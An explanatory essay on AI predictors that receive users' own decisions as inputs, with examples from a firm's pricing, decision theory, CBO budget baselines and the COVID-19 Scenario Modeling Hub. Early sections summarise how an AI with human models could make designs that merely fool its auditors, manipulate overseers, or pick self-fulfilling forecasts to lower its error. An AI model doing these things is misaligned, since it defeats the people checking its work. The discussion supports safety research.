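# Separating a user's own decisions from other people's behaviour in the design of AI predictors

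## Predictors that are told what people will decide

An AI predictor answers questions about what will or would happen and takes no other action. Researchers on the safety of advanced AI have discussed such systems, often called "oracles", for well over a decade. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out a research programme named Scientist AI, cites 2012 work by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom among the earlier versions of the idea. According to *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), the appeal is the hope that a system which only reports on the world will not acquire the drive to reshape it that makes goal-directed systems dangerous.

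Many questions people would want to ask a predictor depend on what other people do. Forecasting people well may require the predictor to represent how they think, and some researchers regard that knowledge as a hazard in itself. One way to avoid this is to tell the predictor what people will decide and ask only what follows. The user (the person or organisation that questions the predictor and will act on the answer) can reasonably do this for their own decision. It is much less clear that they can do it for third parties (anyone else whose decisions affect the outcome, such as a rival, trader, voter or customer). The problem is how to separate the user's decisions from third parties' behaviour, and whether that separation still holds once third parties respond to the user's decision, anticipate it or read about it.

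### A firm considers raising its price

A firm with one rival asks a predictor what will happen to its profit if it raises the price of its product. The firm would earn more on each sale but lose some sales. How many it loses depends on how many customers would switch to the rival's similar product or stop buying. It also depends on the rival, which may keep its price the same and gain the customers who leave, or raise its price too, so that both firms earn more.

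An *exogenous input* is a quantity that the predictor receives as an assumption and does not predict. If the firm says "assume we charge more from next month", the new price is an exogenous input. An *endogenous quantity* is one that the predictor must work out from its inputs and its model, such as the number of units the firm will sell at the new price. A *conditional forecast* is a prediction of what will happen if a stated assumption holds, for example "if you raise your price and the rival keeps its own, your profit will fall".

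Two further terms come from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. A *best response* is the choice that serves a party best, given what the others do. If the rival would earn most by keeping its price unchanged after the firm's increase, then keeping it unchanged is the rival's best response. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which each party's choice is a best response to the others'. A pair of prices is an equilibrium when neither firm could earn more by changing only its own price.

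There is a good reason to make the firm's own price an input, even apart from worries about human models. Suppose the firm asked what its profit would be next year without stating any assumptions. The predictor would have to forecast the firm's pricing decision, which the firm would make after reading the forecast. As *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* points out, an answer that somebody acts on becomes one of the causes of the events it describes. A forecast of a bad year might frighten the firm into a price cut that causes one, while a forecast of a good year might also have come true. A predictor scored against actual events could then, at least in principle, reduce its error by choosing among self-fulfilling answers. If the firm states its price in advance, the forecast can no longer affect profit through that particular decision.

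### Why anyone would leave people out of the model

Here a human model means any part of a system that represents how people think, choose or react, from a statistical regularity to a simulated mind. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) is the fullest short case against building such models into advanced AI. Ramana Kumar was then a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. They were mainly concerned with systems that learn what people approve of in order to do what people want, but also included systems that model or imitate human thought and behaviour for other purposes.

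In the leading example, engineers want to use an artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities across many kinds of task, to design the mass transit of a new city. They run it in isolation on data for a made-up city, then on data for stranger made-up cities to see how it copes with unfamiliar inputs. The designs look sensible and come with metrics and supporting arguments. The engineers must then decide whether to run it on the real city and build the result.

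Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a good deal depends on whether the system models people. The engineers test a design by their own judgement, so it can pass either by being good or by merely looking good to them. A system that models transit but not people has little means of tailoring a design to the engineers' approval, so a design that looks good is fairly strong evidence of a good one. A system with an accurate model of human approval can produce either kind, and if designs that merely look good are easier to produce, the engineers should expect to be fooled. Kumar and Garrabrant say the engineers then lose an independent audit. In more technical terms, modelling humans raises the mutual information (a measure of how much one thing reveals about another) between the system's outputs and the judgement used to check them. They compare the system to a student who prepares for a test by studying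 past tests, whose score can rise while revealing less about how well the student knows the subject.

Leaving human models out of a system does not fully restore the audit. Engineers who repeatedly reject flawed designs, debug the system and try again will tend to end up with whatever design passes their review, even if no version of the system contains any information about engineers. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it acts only between versions, whereas in a system with a human model it acts during the search for an answer, and more often.

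Their next reason concerns ordinary mistakes. Builders with a sound theory of a safe system may still make an error in implementing it and end up with a slightly different system, so they should want similar systems to be safe too. If the intended system has accurate models of people, a similar system could use those models to manipulate people. The knowledge that lets it forecast a reaction also reveals which errors its overseers will make and which loopholes they will miss. In the firm's case, a small fault would be enough to turn a predictor with a detailed model of the firm's managers into one whose forecasts steer them. Kumar and Garrabrant add two other ways for an error to do serious harm. Accidentally reversing the sign of an objective does far more harm if the objective encodes what people value than if it concerns abstract puzzles. And a poorly secured system that cares about human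 values gives outsiders something to threaten. In each case, they argue, the worst outcomes depend on information about people, so a faulty system without that information is less likely to produce them.

The remaining two reasons apply mostly to rich models. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might feel pleasure or pain, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for the mistreatment of such a being. Unexpected agents might also arise, because predicting what a goal-directed reasoner will do can turn into a search through a space that contains such reasoners. A system built to predict may then end up with a part that pursues its own aims. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling makes this more likely, but only slightly. A curve that relates past prices to past sales seems to raise neither worry, although it counts as a human model on the broad definition.

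Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is hard to specify a useful task without drawing on what people want, and that modelling people may give the best performance on some tasks. They also concede that even tasks which look independent of people leak some information about them. A transit system is for human passengers, and a collection of puzzles reveals something about its designer. This concession matters more for the firm's question than for either of their examples, since a firm's profit depends largely on other people's decisions to buy. Kumar and Garrabrant do not claim that their arguments are decisive, but they do say that, to the extent that modelling humans is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all. This leaves open whether the safety reasons still hold for a predictor that models some people and not others.

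### The design as a recipe

If a predictor is useful and human models are dangerous, an obvious thought is to supply the human part by hand. The *exogenous-input design* is a predictor that receives human decisions as exogenous inputs so that it need not model the people who make them. As a recipe:

1. List the human decisions on which the answer depends.
2. Have the user fix a value for each of them.
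3. Let the predictor work out everything else.

This is plausible for the firm's own price. The firm sets the price, so it knows which values are worth assuming and can make the assumption true if it likes the forecast. The predictor doesn't need a theory of how the firm's managers decide, and the firm can compare forecasts at several prices.

Comparing the forecasts is still difficult because the firm will charge only one price, and only the forecast for that price can be checked against a result. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that a decision maker cannot count on conditional forecasts to lead to the best action. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) responds to this result with a scheme that uses several predictors. In an older remedy, the decision maker chooses at random, giving every action some chance, so that any of the forecasts might be checked. However, as *Joint Scoring Rules* notes,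 people often cannot commit to risking a sufficiently bad action. These difficulties concern getting accurate forecasts from the predictor, and the firm still sets its own price.

The second step of the recipe is already doubtful when the input is the rival's price. The firm can enter a number, and the predictor may return a sound conditional forecast, but the rival is free to charge something else. If the firm assumes that the rival will match its increase and the rival leaves its price unchanged, the forecast described a situation that never occurred. The firm also cannot use one good guess throughout, because the rival's price may well differ with each price the firm considers. To fill in the input properly, the firm would need to know how the rival would respond to every option, which is a large part of what it wanted the predictor for.

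The formalism does not prevent the mistake. *Exogenous Variable*, a statistics.com glossary entry, defines an exogenous variable as one with no causal arrows leading to it from other variables in the model, and adds that the same variable may be exogenous in one model and endogenous in another with the same variables. The label therefore depends on the modeller's choice. Calling the rival's price exogenous removes an arrow from the diagram, but the rival can still react as freely as before.

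Customers raise a different difficulty, because no firm could list their decisions one by one. A firm could instead give the predictor a table of expected sales at each pair of prices. That table would still be a simple human model, because it summarises how people react, so the firm would be doing the modelling instead of the predictor.

Climate science has long worked in roughly the way the recipe describes. JRC's *Climate projection*, a page from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that credits the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, defines a projection as a simulation of how the climate would respond if greenhouse gases and aerosols followed an assumed future path. This path, or scenario, rests on assumptions about social, economic and technological developments that may or may not come true, and this dependence distinguishes a projection from a prediction. The method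 works well in climate science partly because, once the modellers have fixed the emissions, they only have to simulate physical processes, which do not change in anticipation of a policy such as a carbon tax. It also has a limitation that the firm might not accept, since a projection on its own does not show how likely its scenario is. A firm that fixed both its own price and the rival's would face the same limitation, and the answer would help it see what is at stake but would not help it much in deciding.

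No published AI safety proposal appears to set out exactly this design, although several come close. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes an AI whose designers prevent it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. It shares the aim of keeping people out of the AI's modelling but does not ask users to supply their decisions. It also requires a reliable way to tell whenever the system is trying to model a human, including when it models something that humans partly affect. This requirement would be a problem for the exogenous-input design, because market prices and sales figures are clear examples of such things. A commenter on the entry doubted that anyone would accept so large a loss of ability for safety, and thought that a system that became dangerous only once it started thinking about people must already have something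 deeply wrong with it.

Scientist AI, the best-developed current plan for a system that only predicts, takes the opposite approach. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want their predictor to model other agents' planning and deception. It also forecasts the effects of its own published answers, and treats each answer as an *intervention*, a variable set from outside, so the answer's value is not evidence about its usual causes. The plan relies for safety on a training process that never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. If Bengio and colleagues are right that such a predictor can forecast people without acquiring aims of its own, this removes part of the motive for the exogenous-input design. However, their argument depends on assumptions about training, and it covers harm from the predictor's own misalignment,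 not the independence of audits or the moral standing of simulated people.

### Two ways the design can fail

The first failure is a *loss of independence*, where the user's decision can no longer be set freely while everything else is predicted. The recipe lets the firm vary its price while the predictor works out the consequences. This goes wrong if something that should stay fixed already changes with that price. Suppose the firm sets its prices with a computer program, and the rival has a copy, runs it every night and feeds the result into its own pricing formula. The predictor cannot then assume that the firm's program will choose a higher price tonight while the rival's price stays the same, because the copy would have chosen the higher price too. This problem doesn't depend on modelling anyone's mind, and a predictor with no human models would also face it.

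The second failure is a *return of human models*, in which the predictor has to model people after all, perhaps including the user. This can happen without any copied software. Suppose the firm chooses a price freely and posts it in public, and the rival's managers see it and decide what to do. The firm's price is still a sound exogenous input, but forecasting profit now requires some view of how those managers choose. If the managers must instead set their price before the firm announces its own, they will try to guess the firm's price. Predicting the managers then involves predicting their guess, and to reproduce a good guess the predictor may need a model of the firm's own decision makers, whom the recipe was supposed to leave out. If the guess is good enough, it also varies with the firm's decision, and both failures occur together.

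## Which decisions a user can specify

Under the recipe, the user fixes a value for every human decision that the answer depends on. This works for the firm's own price but not for its rival's, and many of the decisions users would want to enter fall between these two cases. A retailer would like to enter what its shops will charge next year, a party leader would like to enter what the governing coalition will do, and a government would like to enter what the law will be in 2040. Each of these decisions is only partly the user's own, so the recipe also needs a way to determine how much of it the user can enter as an assumption.

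### Four possible tests

Someone writing the rules for such a predictor could reasonably apply any of four tests to a proposed input:

- *Control*: the user can bring it about by deciding to.
- *Authority*: the user has the right to decide it.
- *Action*: it is something the user does, or a policy rule (a plan that says what the user will do in each circumstance), as opposed to a result the user hopes for.
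- *Follow-through*: the user will carry it out.

The action test is the easiest to justify. Suppose the firm enters "we gain five points of market share" and asks about its profit. Its share could rise because it cut its price, because its product improved or because the rival's factory burned down, and profit would differ a great deal between these cases. The prediction therefore depends on a guess about the cause, which may well involve the rival or the customers, whose behaviour the firm hoped to keep out of the question. The firm also can't do much with the answer, because it can't directly choose to gain five points of market share.

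Control and authority usually go together, so they are easy to confuse. A clerk with the password to the firm's pricing system controls tomorrow's prices but has no authority over them. If the clerk asks what a 10 per cent increase would do to tomorrow's sales, the answer can be sound, because the clerk can make the increase happen. It is a poor guide to next month's sales only because the clerk's boss will notice the increase by then. A health minister, by contrast, may have full authority to order every hospital to see emergency patients within four hours, but the waiting time depends on doctors, nurses and the number of people who fall ill. A forecast that assumes hospitals meet the four-hour limit describes a result she cannot bring about just by deciding on it.

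The test for follow-through should be whether the user would carry out an option if they chose it. This is plainly true when a firm changes a price by pressing a key, but less obvious when it resolves to visit every customer twice a year. The test should not require that the user will in fact choose the option. If the firm could enter only the price it will in fact charge, somebody would first have to predict its choice, and comparing several prices would be pointless because at most one could meet the test.

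### Deciding and predicting

Philosophers disagree about whether people can predict their own choices while making them. According to the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction, someone deciding between options cannot rationally assign a probability to choosing each one. Wolfgang Spohn defended a version of this thesis in 1977, as did Isaac Levi in several later works. If they are right, convenience is not the only reason to make the user's choice an input, because a user who is still deciding cannot rationally give a probability for it.

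One argument for the thesis concerns betting. Rabinowicz sets it out, before criticising it, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). A common way to measure someone's confidence that an event will happen is to ask what they would pay for a ticket that pays out if it does. Someone who would pay up to £70 for a ticket that pays £100 thinks the event about 70 per cent likely. Suppose the owner of the firm reckons that raising its price would leave her £1,000 worse off than leaving it alone. A ticket that pays £500 if the firm raises its price is worthless to her, because she would have to lose £1,000 to collect it. A ticket that pays £2,000 is worth up to £1,000, since she could buy it, raise the price and collect, and one that pays £10,000 is worth up to £9,000. The usual measure would put her confidence in the increase at 0, 50 and 90 per cent, although only the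 payout has changed. What she would pay depends on what she gains by making the ticket pay out, so it doesn't measure a belief.

The other argument that Rabinowicz examines is that such probabilities would be useless anyway. In standard decision theory the owner scores each option *a* by its expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* if *a*) × U(*a*, *s*)

Here *s* ranges over the ways the world might turn out, P(*s* if *a*) is the probability of *s* if she takes option *a*, and U(*a*, *s*) is how good the result would be for her. She needs to know how likely customers are to leave if she raises the price. The sum does not include the probability that she will raise it.

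Levi also worried about people being sure of their own rationality. Someone certain of choosing the best option must give every other option a probability of zero. Those options then no longer seem possible to her, so a rule for picking the best option has only one option to apply to.

Rabinowicz concludes that deliberation need not crowd out self-prediction. The betting argument depends on a conceptual link between probabilities and betting rates, and anyone who rejects the link can say that bets are a bad way to measure this particular belief. Levi's reply, *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, written for Rabinowicz's sixtieth birthday, stands by the thesis and its importance for theories of rational choice and for game theory. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) goes further than Rabinowicz. It rebuts arguments for the thesis from agency, vacuity, betting and decision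 theory, and suggests several uses for probabilities of one's own options. Such probabilities could help a shop owner plan, for instance. If she is still undecided but 90 per cent sure that she will end up raising the price, she might order new labels today because the printer needs a week.

The example of the labels suggests a view that draws on both sides. Vavova, replying to Hájek, describes the thesis as the claim that when you are deciding what to do, it is not rational to use predictions of what you are likely to do. You can still have a probability for your own choice, as long as you don't use it to make that choice. The owner can use the 90 per cent to order labels and still think it a strange reason for raising the price, because being likely to do something is not a reason to do it.

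*Prediction and Decision* (2026) gives an example of prediction without decision. You volunteer for a psychology experiment, and neuroscientists implant a chip that lets them control your thoughts and so your behaviour. They tell you they will send you for a walk around campus at lunchtime, and you believe them. You now predict that you will go for a walk, but you haven't decided to. A decision would also have given you a view of your future, but one based on your reasons for walking rather than on evidence that you will.

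The exogenous-input design does not depend on the strong thesis. It needs only the weaker claim that users can compare their options without first predicting which one they will choose, and in ordinary cases they can. The difference between deciding and predicting also explains why the rival's price is unlike the firm's own. The owner has to decide what her firm will charge by weighing reasons, but weighing reasons cannot settle the rival's price, so she has to predict it from evidence about the rival.

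The thesis does not show that others cannot predict the owner's choice. Even if she cannot assign it a probability, her rival can, and so can an AI system with enough data about her. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) discusses the stronger claim that an agent's freedom sometimes prevents outsiders from predicting her choice too, even when they have full information about her and she does not choose at random. But that claim could not distinguish users from third parties, because rivals also deliberate.

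The argument also does not apply to decisions far in the future. The owner is deciding what to charge now, but she will decide next spring's price when the time comes, perhaps in a different mood and with different figures. She can form intentions about that price now, but she can also look at how well she has kept such intentions in the past.

### The user's later self

The standard example comes from *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986). In the version in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (Chung, 2019), Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting the work off and never write it, and nobody would review the book, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, the outcome is somewhere in between.

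Actualists judge an option by what the person would actually do after taking it, so they say the professor ought to decline. Possibilists judge it by the best course of action open to the person. The best thing the professor can do is accept and write, so they say he ought to accept. *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the dispute as one over whether facts about how people would freely act help determine their obligations.

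Jackson and Pargetter defended actualism, which has an awkward consequence in this case. On their view the professor ought to say no, and he also ought to say yes and then write, but he can't do both. Their reply, quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that he ought to say no only because he would not write if he said yes. If he did say yes and write, it would be false that he would not write, and the reason for saying no would disappear. So he can still do everything he ought. According to another passage, quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), evaluating options is different from selecting the right set of options to evaluate, and the right set depends on the question being asked.

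A predictor raises the same problem of selection. If the professor enters "I accept", the predictor needs a model of him to work out whether he will write the review. If he enters "I accept and write the review", it needs no such model, and it can return a favourable forecast that is accurate for that input but describes something that will never happen. For illustration, if a written review is worth 10, declining 5, and accepting without writing it 0, then accepting is worth 10 times the probability that he writes. Accepting therefore beats declining only if that probability is above one half, but the second input implicitly sets it to one.

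Actualists and possibilists disagree about what the professor ought to do, but they have no reason to disagree about what would happen if he accepted. A forecast should therefore follow the actualist's method, whoever is right about obligation. The possibilist can still fairly object that the professor might read that he won't write the review, decline, and feel that the matter was out of his hands. *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) rejects a blanket ban on using self-predictions in deliberation, but argues that the standards for a fully rational and strong-willed person keep some independent weight even for people who fall short of them. This gives the professor a reason to ask both what he could achieve and what he should expect.

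A user can also change what his present decision covers. If he has a finished draft and tells his assistant to send it to the journal on Friday, he has settled his own part today. If he instead promises to pay a friend £500 should a review be late, he has changed his incentives but must still choose later whether to finish on time. The promise is a good input to the predictor, which must still predict whether the promise will work. Software makes the stronger kind of commitment easy for some users. A firm that programs its system to raise prices by 2 per cent on the first of each month has settled next year's prices about as firmly as anyone can, provided that nobody switches the program off.

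### Staff, partners and successors

Any organisation with employees faces the professor's problem. Suppose a retailer decides that all 200 of its shops will charge a new price from Monday. If head office sets the prices on the tills electronically, every shop will charge the new price, barring faults. If shop managers change the labels by hand, some will do it late, and a few may keep the old price for regular customers. Head office then controls only the instruction. The managers are supposed to obey, but the share of shops that follow the instruction is an endogenous quantity, and forecasting it takes a human model, even if that is only a record of how many shops followed the last one. If the record shows that nearly all of them did, head office can reasonably round up and enter the price rather than the instruction. This is still a forecast, but it has so little uncertainty that it hardly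 matters who makes it.

Which decisions a user can specify depends on who counts as the user. Suppose a party holds 40 of the 100 seats in a parliament and governs with a partner that holds 15. The party's leader wants to use a predictor to find out how a tax cut would affect growth. If her members reliably vote together, she can enter "we propose the cut and vote for it". She can't enter "the cut becomes law", because that takes at least 11 more votes, and her coalition partner has less reason to obey her than her own members do. It may refuse or ask for something in return. If the leaders of both parties agree on the cut and use the predictor together, they can enter "the cut becomes law", because they command 55 votes between them.

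Letting several parties act as one user is useful, but they could abuse it. The firm and its rival could agree on their prices and enter both. Competition law in most countries forbids this, even though the two companies jointly control those prices. A joint user also lasts only as long as the agreement does. Once the smaller party starts to consider leaving the coalition, the leader has to predict its votes again.

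A government with a majority can pass a carbon tax that is due to rise every year until 2045. But it will probably be out of office for most of that period, and any later government can repeal the tax, having never agreed to it. "The tax follows this path until 2045" is therefore partly a claim about politicians and voters in the 2030s. The government can make repeal harder, for example by paying out the revenue as a popular rebate. It can properly specify the rebate as an input because the rebate is a present act, but whether the rebate protects the tax is a prediction about people.

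Governments often want the forecast under unchanged law all the same, because it gives them something to measure their own proposals against.

### How Congress's forecasters draw the line

Each year, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget and economic projections for the US Congress, has to separate Congress's decisions from everyone else's behaviour. Its central product is the baseline, a projection of federal revenues, spending and deficits for the current year and the next ten. In a primer on the baseline, CBO explains that it assumes current laws on taxes and spending generally stay in place, which gives Congress a benchmark for its own proposals. When CBO estimates the cost of a bill, it assumes the bill becomes law and calculates how the budget would differ from the baseline.

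Even "current law" is incomplete. Congress sets much of its spending one year at a time, so there is often no law to hold fixed for later years. Under 2 USC 907, the assumption is roughly that the present year's funding continues, adjusted for inflation and a few other things. Nobody expects Congress to do exactly this, but the assumption gives every bill the same starting point.

CBO's *conventional estimates* of a proposal's cost include predictions of how people would respond to it, although it is commonly believed that they ignore behaviour. Gullo's *Dynamic Analysis at the U.S. Congressional Budget Office* gives the example of a proposal that makes people more likely to claim a government benefit. A conventional estimate includes that response but leaves out any change in the size of the economy. *Dynamic analysis* adds responses that would change total output, such as people working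 more or firms investing more, and their effects on the budget. Elmendorf, Hubbard and Williams (2024) report that the official estimates for proposed legislation still come almost entirely from the conventional method, and that the agencies have published relatively few dynamic analyses, generally separate from the official figures.

A large tax and spending law of July 2025, the 2025 reconciliation act, shows how the two methods fit together. CBO first published a conventional estimate, which also left out the law's effect on the government's interest payments. CBO later put those extra debt-service costs at $718 billion over 2025–2034. In a paper on the methods behind its dynamic figures, CBO (2026) describes how it estimated the act's short-term effect on output:

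ΔY = ΔD × demand multiplier

ΔD is the change in demand for goods and services that the policy causes directly, and ΔY is the resulting change in output. To find ΔD, CBO divides households into two groups. Households in the first group cannot borrow or save to smooth their spending, and they spend all of any extra income in the year they receive it. Those in the second spend 2 cents of each extra dollar of lifetime income. CBO's central multiplier is 1.15 over four quarters, with a range of 0.38 to 1.90. On the central figures, a one-off payment of $100 adds about $115 to output over the year if it goes to the first group, and about $2.30 if it goes to the second. Over eight quarters the central multiplier falls to 0.50. CBO says that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, responds more strongly to such policies when interest rates are not near zero. So CBO uses fairly coarse statistical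 rules to predict the behaviour of households, firms, state governments and the central bank, while it holds Congress's decisions fixed.

The President and the federal agencies are harder to classify. In a letter to the chairman of the House Budget Committee, CBO (2007) said that it could not avoid forecasting many of the administration's actions, such as the timing of oil and gas leasing or the rules for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. When CBO was quite uncertain whether an action would happen, it typically counted half of the possible effect. This guess about a third party changes the apparent cost of the client's own choices. Suppose a regulation would save $10 billion and CBO thinks it is as likely as not to be issued. The baseline already includes $5 billion of savings, so CBO would estimate that a bill requiring the regulation saves only $5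 billion and that a bill forbidding it costs $5 billion.

CBO does not try to predict court rulings or what it calls nonroutine changes in administrative policy. Under a long-standing agreement with the budget committees, it leaves a proposed change out of the baseline until the administration has taken a clear, official and public action that sets out the details. Its projections can therefore be far off when policy changes. In its review of projections for fiscal year 2025, CBO (2026) reports that it had projected $76 billion of customs duties based on the tariffs in force on 17 January 2025. The new administration then raised tariffs, and the government collected $195 billion.

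The same review shows how CBO keeps its client's decisions apart from its own mistakes. Before comparing a projection with the outcome, it adds the estimated effects of any laws that Congress passed in the meantime. A new tax law therefore doesn't count as a forecasting error, although a poor estimate of what that law would cost does. CBO makes no such correction for administrative actions, because they can be hard to separate from other causes, and counts them as errors. This time it also published figures without customs duties:

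| Fiscal year 2025, after adding later laws | June 2024 projection | January 2025 projection | Average size of past errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenues | $334bn too low (6%) | $203bn too low (4%) | 6% |
| Spending | $121bn too low (2%) | $102bn too low (1%) | 3% |
| Deficit | $214bn too high (0.7% of GDP) | $101bn too high (0.3% of GDP) | 1.1% of GDP |
| Deficit without customs duties | $95bn too high (0.3% of GDP) | $13bn too low (under 0.05% of GDP) | 1.1% of GDP |

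The last row makes the January projection look somewhat more accurate than it was, because two errors nearly cancelled out. Without customs duties, CBO still underestimated revenues by $89 billion and spending by $102 billion. But customs duties account for more than half of the January error in revenues.

Errors were larger in other years, sometimes for the same reason. CBO (2025) reports that its May 2023 projections for fiscal year 2024 were too low by 1 per cent for revenues, 6 per cent for spending and 1.1 per cent of GDP for the deficit. In testimony about fiscal year 2023, CBO (2024) attributed roughly $125 billion of its underestimate to changes that the Department of Education made to outstanding student loans after CBO had finished its projections. About $60 billion more came from the cost of dealing with four bank failures, which nobody in government had chosen.

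Holding the law fixed comes close to passing the control test for Congress as a whole, which can change the law, subject to the President's veto, or leave it alone by doing nothing. For a single senator, the same assumption would be a forecast about colleagues. Over ten years, the assumption fails the follow-through test even for Congress as a whole, because the Congress that asks for a baseline cannot control later ones, and CBO says that changes in law invariably push budgetary outcomes away from its estimates. CBO can still use the assumption because it presents the baseline as a benchmark.

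CBO holds the administration's tariff policy fixed, which is harder to defend on grounds of control because the administration is a third party, but there is a practical defence. A forecast of what a new President would do about tariffs in his first months would have been little better than a guess, and an office that must stay nonpartisan has good reason not to publish guesses about politicians. Readers of the baseline at least knew which tariffs it assumed. But a reader who wanted to know how much money the government would have in 2025 needed a prediction of the President's next move, which the baseline did not contain.

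### Assuming what planners do not decide

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began work in December 2020, went much further and fixed quantities that largely depended on what millions of people would do. It coordinated several independent teams that projected the epidemic months ahead. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty* (2023), the first version of the hub's own evaluation, lists uncertainty about how human action will affect transmission among the reasons why forecasts fail beyond a few weeks. The hub therefore assumed values for the things that were hardest to foresee and asked the teams to project what would follow.

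Howerton and colleagues (2023) report the full evaluation in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*. The hub ran 16 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022 and released 14 of them. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for 12 to 52 weeks. Nearly every round had four scenarios, which combined two values of one uncertain quantity with two values of another, for example low or high vaccine uptake with a less or more transmissible variant. The hub pooled the teams' projections into a single one for each scenario.

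The organisers generally chose each pair of values so that the truth would fall between them. Howerton and colleagues could check this for 19 of the 28 pairs, and it held for 14. All five misses were among the 11 pairs about how many people would be vaccinated. The truth fell between the values for all eight pairs about biology (how easily a variant spread, how severe it was, how fast immunity faded). This suggests that people's behaviour was harder to bracket than the virus's biology, but the comparison is a little unfair. Howerton and colleagues judged the biological assumptions against published estimates that vary among themselves, and in the early rounds vaccination depended on supply as well as willingness. They had no data to check the assumptions about restrictions such as distancing, and those assumptions might have done even worse.

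Where scenarios gave vaccination coverage month by month, actual coverage fell between the two values in 55 per cent of the weeks. The share ranged from 12 per cent in the fourth round to 100 per cent in three others. Both values were too low in the seventh round and too high in the sixteenth, which concerned booster doses.

However, new variants were the most common reason a scenario became obsolete. In 7 of the 14 public rounds, an unforeseen variant became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. Nobody decided that this would happen, so a perfect model of every American's intentions would not have kept the scenarios from becoming obsolete.

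A scenario projection can be wrong because its assumptions were wrong or because the models were, and Howerton and colleagues tried to separate the two. They dropped the weeks after an unforeseen variant became dominant and picked the scenarios closest to events, which left 31 per cent of the combinations of scenario and week. In these, the hub's 95 per cent intervals contained the true value about 79 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for a typical single model. The hub's pooled projection clearly beat a naive model that assumed cases would stay at their current level. It did worse than forecasts made only four weeks ahead, but those forecasts had more recent data for most of the period.

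The scenarios whose assumptions were closest to events produced the best projections in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, a scenario with worse assumptions, or one that ran past the arrival of a new variant, scored at least as well. Howerton and colleagues conclude that the hub was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. Accurate assumptions helped, but an error elsewhere in a model could easily cancel the benefit.

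The hub's projections were worst for the wave caused by the Delta variant in the summer of 2021. They missed both its timing and its size, even though the hub's assumptions about how fast Delta would spread were good, as were its assumptions about vaccination in one of the two rounds. Howerton and colleagues suggest several causes: vaccine protection faded faster than expected, Delta differed from earlier variants, and people changed their behaviour when cases fell in early summer. The last cause is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to avoid modelling people's behaviour by fixing a few numbers about it. The hub had fixed how many people would get vaccinated, but people were also deciding every day whether to go out, partly in response to the epidemic the teams were trying to project. During the first Omicron wave, when behaviour was fairly stable, the projections did very well, although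 Howerton and colleagues are not sure why.

The scenarios can still be useful. Public health officials used some of them to compare policies, including whether to offer vaccines to children and whether to recommend new boosters to a wide range of ages. Howerton and colleagues point out that such decisions depend on the contrast between scenarios with and without the measure, which may be informative even if neither scenario comes true. But officials could decide only whether to authorise and recommend a booster, while members of the public decided whether to take it. Building high uptake into a scenario as part of the policy is the same mistake as a head office assuming that every shop will change its labels.

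### What control has to mean

The control test still works in these cases if control is defined strictly. An input is legitimate when the user's present decision is enough to make it true, without a further choice by anyone, including the user at a later date. This definition makes a separate action test unnecessary, because "we gain market share" fails for the same reason as "every shop changes its labels". It also covers follow-through, because when a decision takes months to carry out, the user controls the first step and has to predict the rest.

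A user's authority to make a decision doesn't make a forecast accurate, as the examples of the clerk and the minister show in opposite ways. It does affect whether the decision will last and whether anyone should help the user plan it. For example, the owners of a predictor might reasonably refuse to compare cartel prices for two firms, even if the firms could easily agree on them.

If users can enter only decisions they strictly control, they can enter few things. Most plans, and nearly all policy rules, are series of later choices. A central bank that publishes projections for a planned path of interest rates, for example, still has to vote on each step. Users can decide more of a plan now by automating it or by giving up the power to change their minds, but this has obvious drawbacks when circumstances change. Otherwise, the predictor has to estimate whether they will stick to the plan.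 This brings a model of the user's behaviour back into the system, though perhaps only a crude one, such as the share of past plans that the user kept to.

Users may still enter values that fail the test, as the hub did with vaccination and CBO does with tariffs, but these values are scenarios, and choosing them doesn't make them come true. Recording them separately from the user's own decisions helps explain why a prediction missed. CBO can tell Congress how much of a missed projection came from Congress's later laws because it tracks those laws. Similarly, a firm that had recorded "rival matches our increase" as an assumption about another company would know to check that first if its profit fell short.

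## Supposing a decision and learning of it

If a firm can launch a product simply by deciding to, the launch decision is an input that meets the strict standard of control. The predictor can still misuse that input by treating "we launch" as news rather than as a supposition about what the firm does. News of a launch is usually evidence about the market, because firms tend to launch when the market looks good.

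### One launch, two forecasts

Suppose demand for a new kind of product is equally likely to be strong or weak. Firms can't observe demand directly, but they can estimate it fairly well from surveys and early orders, so they launch in 90 per cent of cases when demand is strong and 10 per cent when it is weak. A launch succeeds 80 per cent of the time when demand is strong and 20 per cent when it is weak.

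In a hypothetical group of 200 firms, 100 face strong demand and 100 face weak demand. Of those facing strong demand, 90 launch and 72 succeed. Of those facing weak demand, 10 launch and 2 succeed. An investor who knows only that a firm has launched should put its chance of success at 74 per cent. A new owner who orders a firm to launch without looking at the market should put the chance at only 50 per cent, because if all 200 firms received such an order, 80 of those facing strong demand and 20 of those facing weak demand would succeed.

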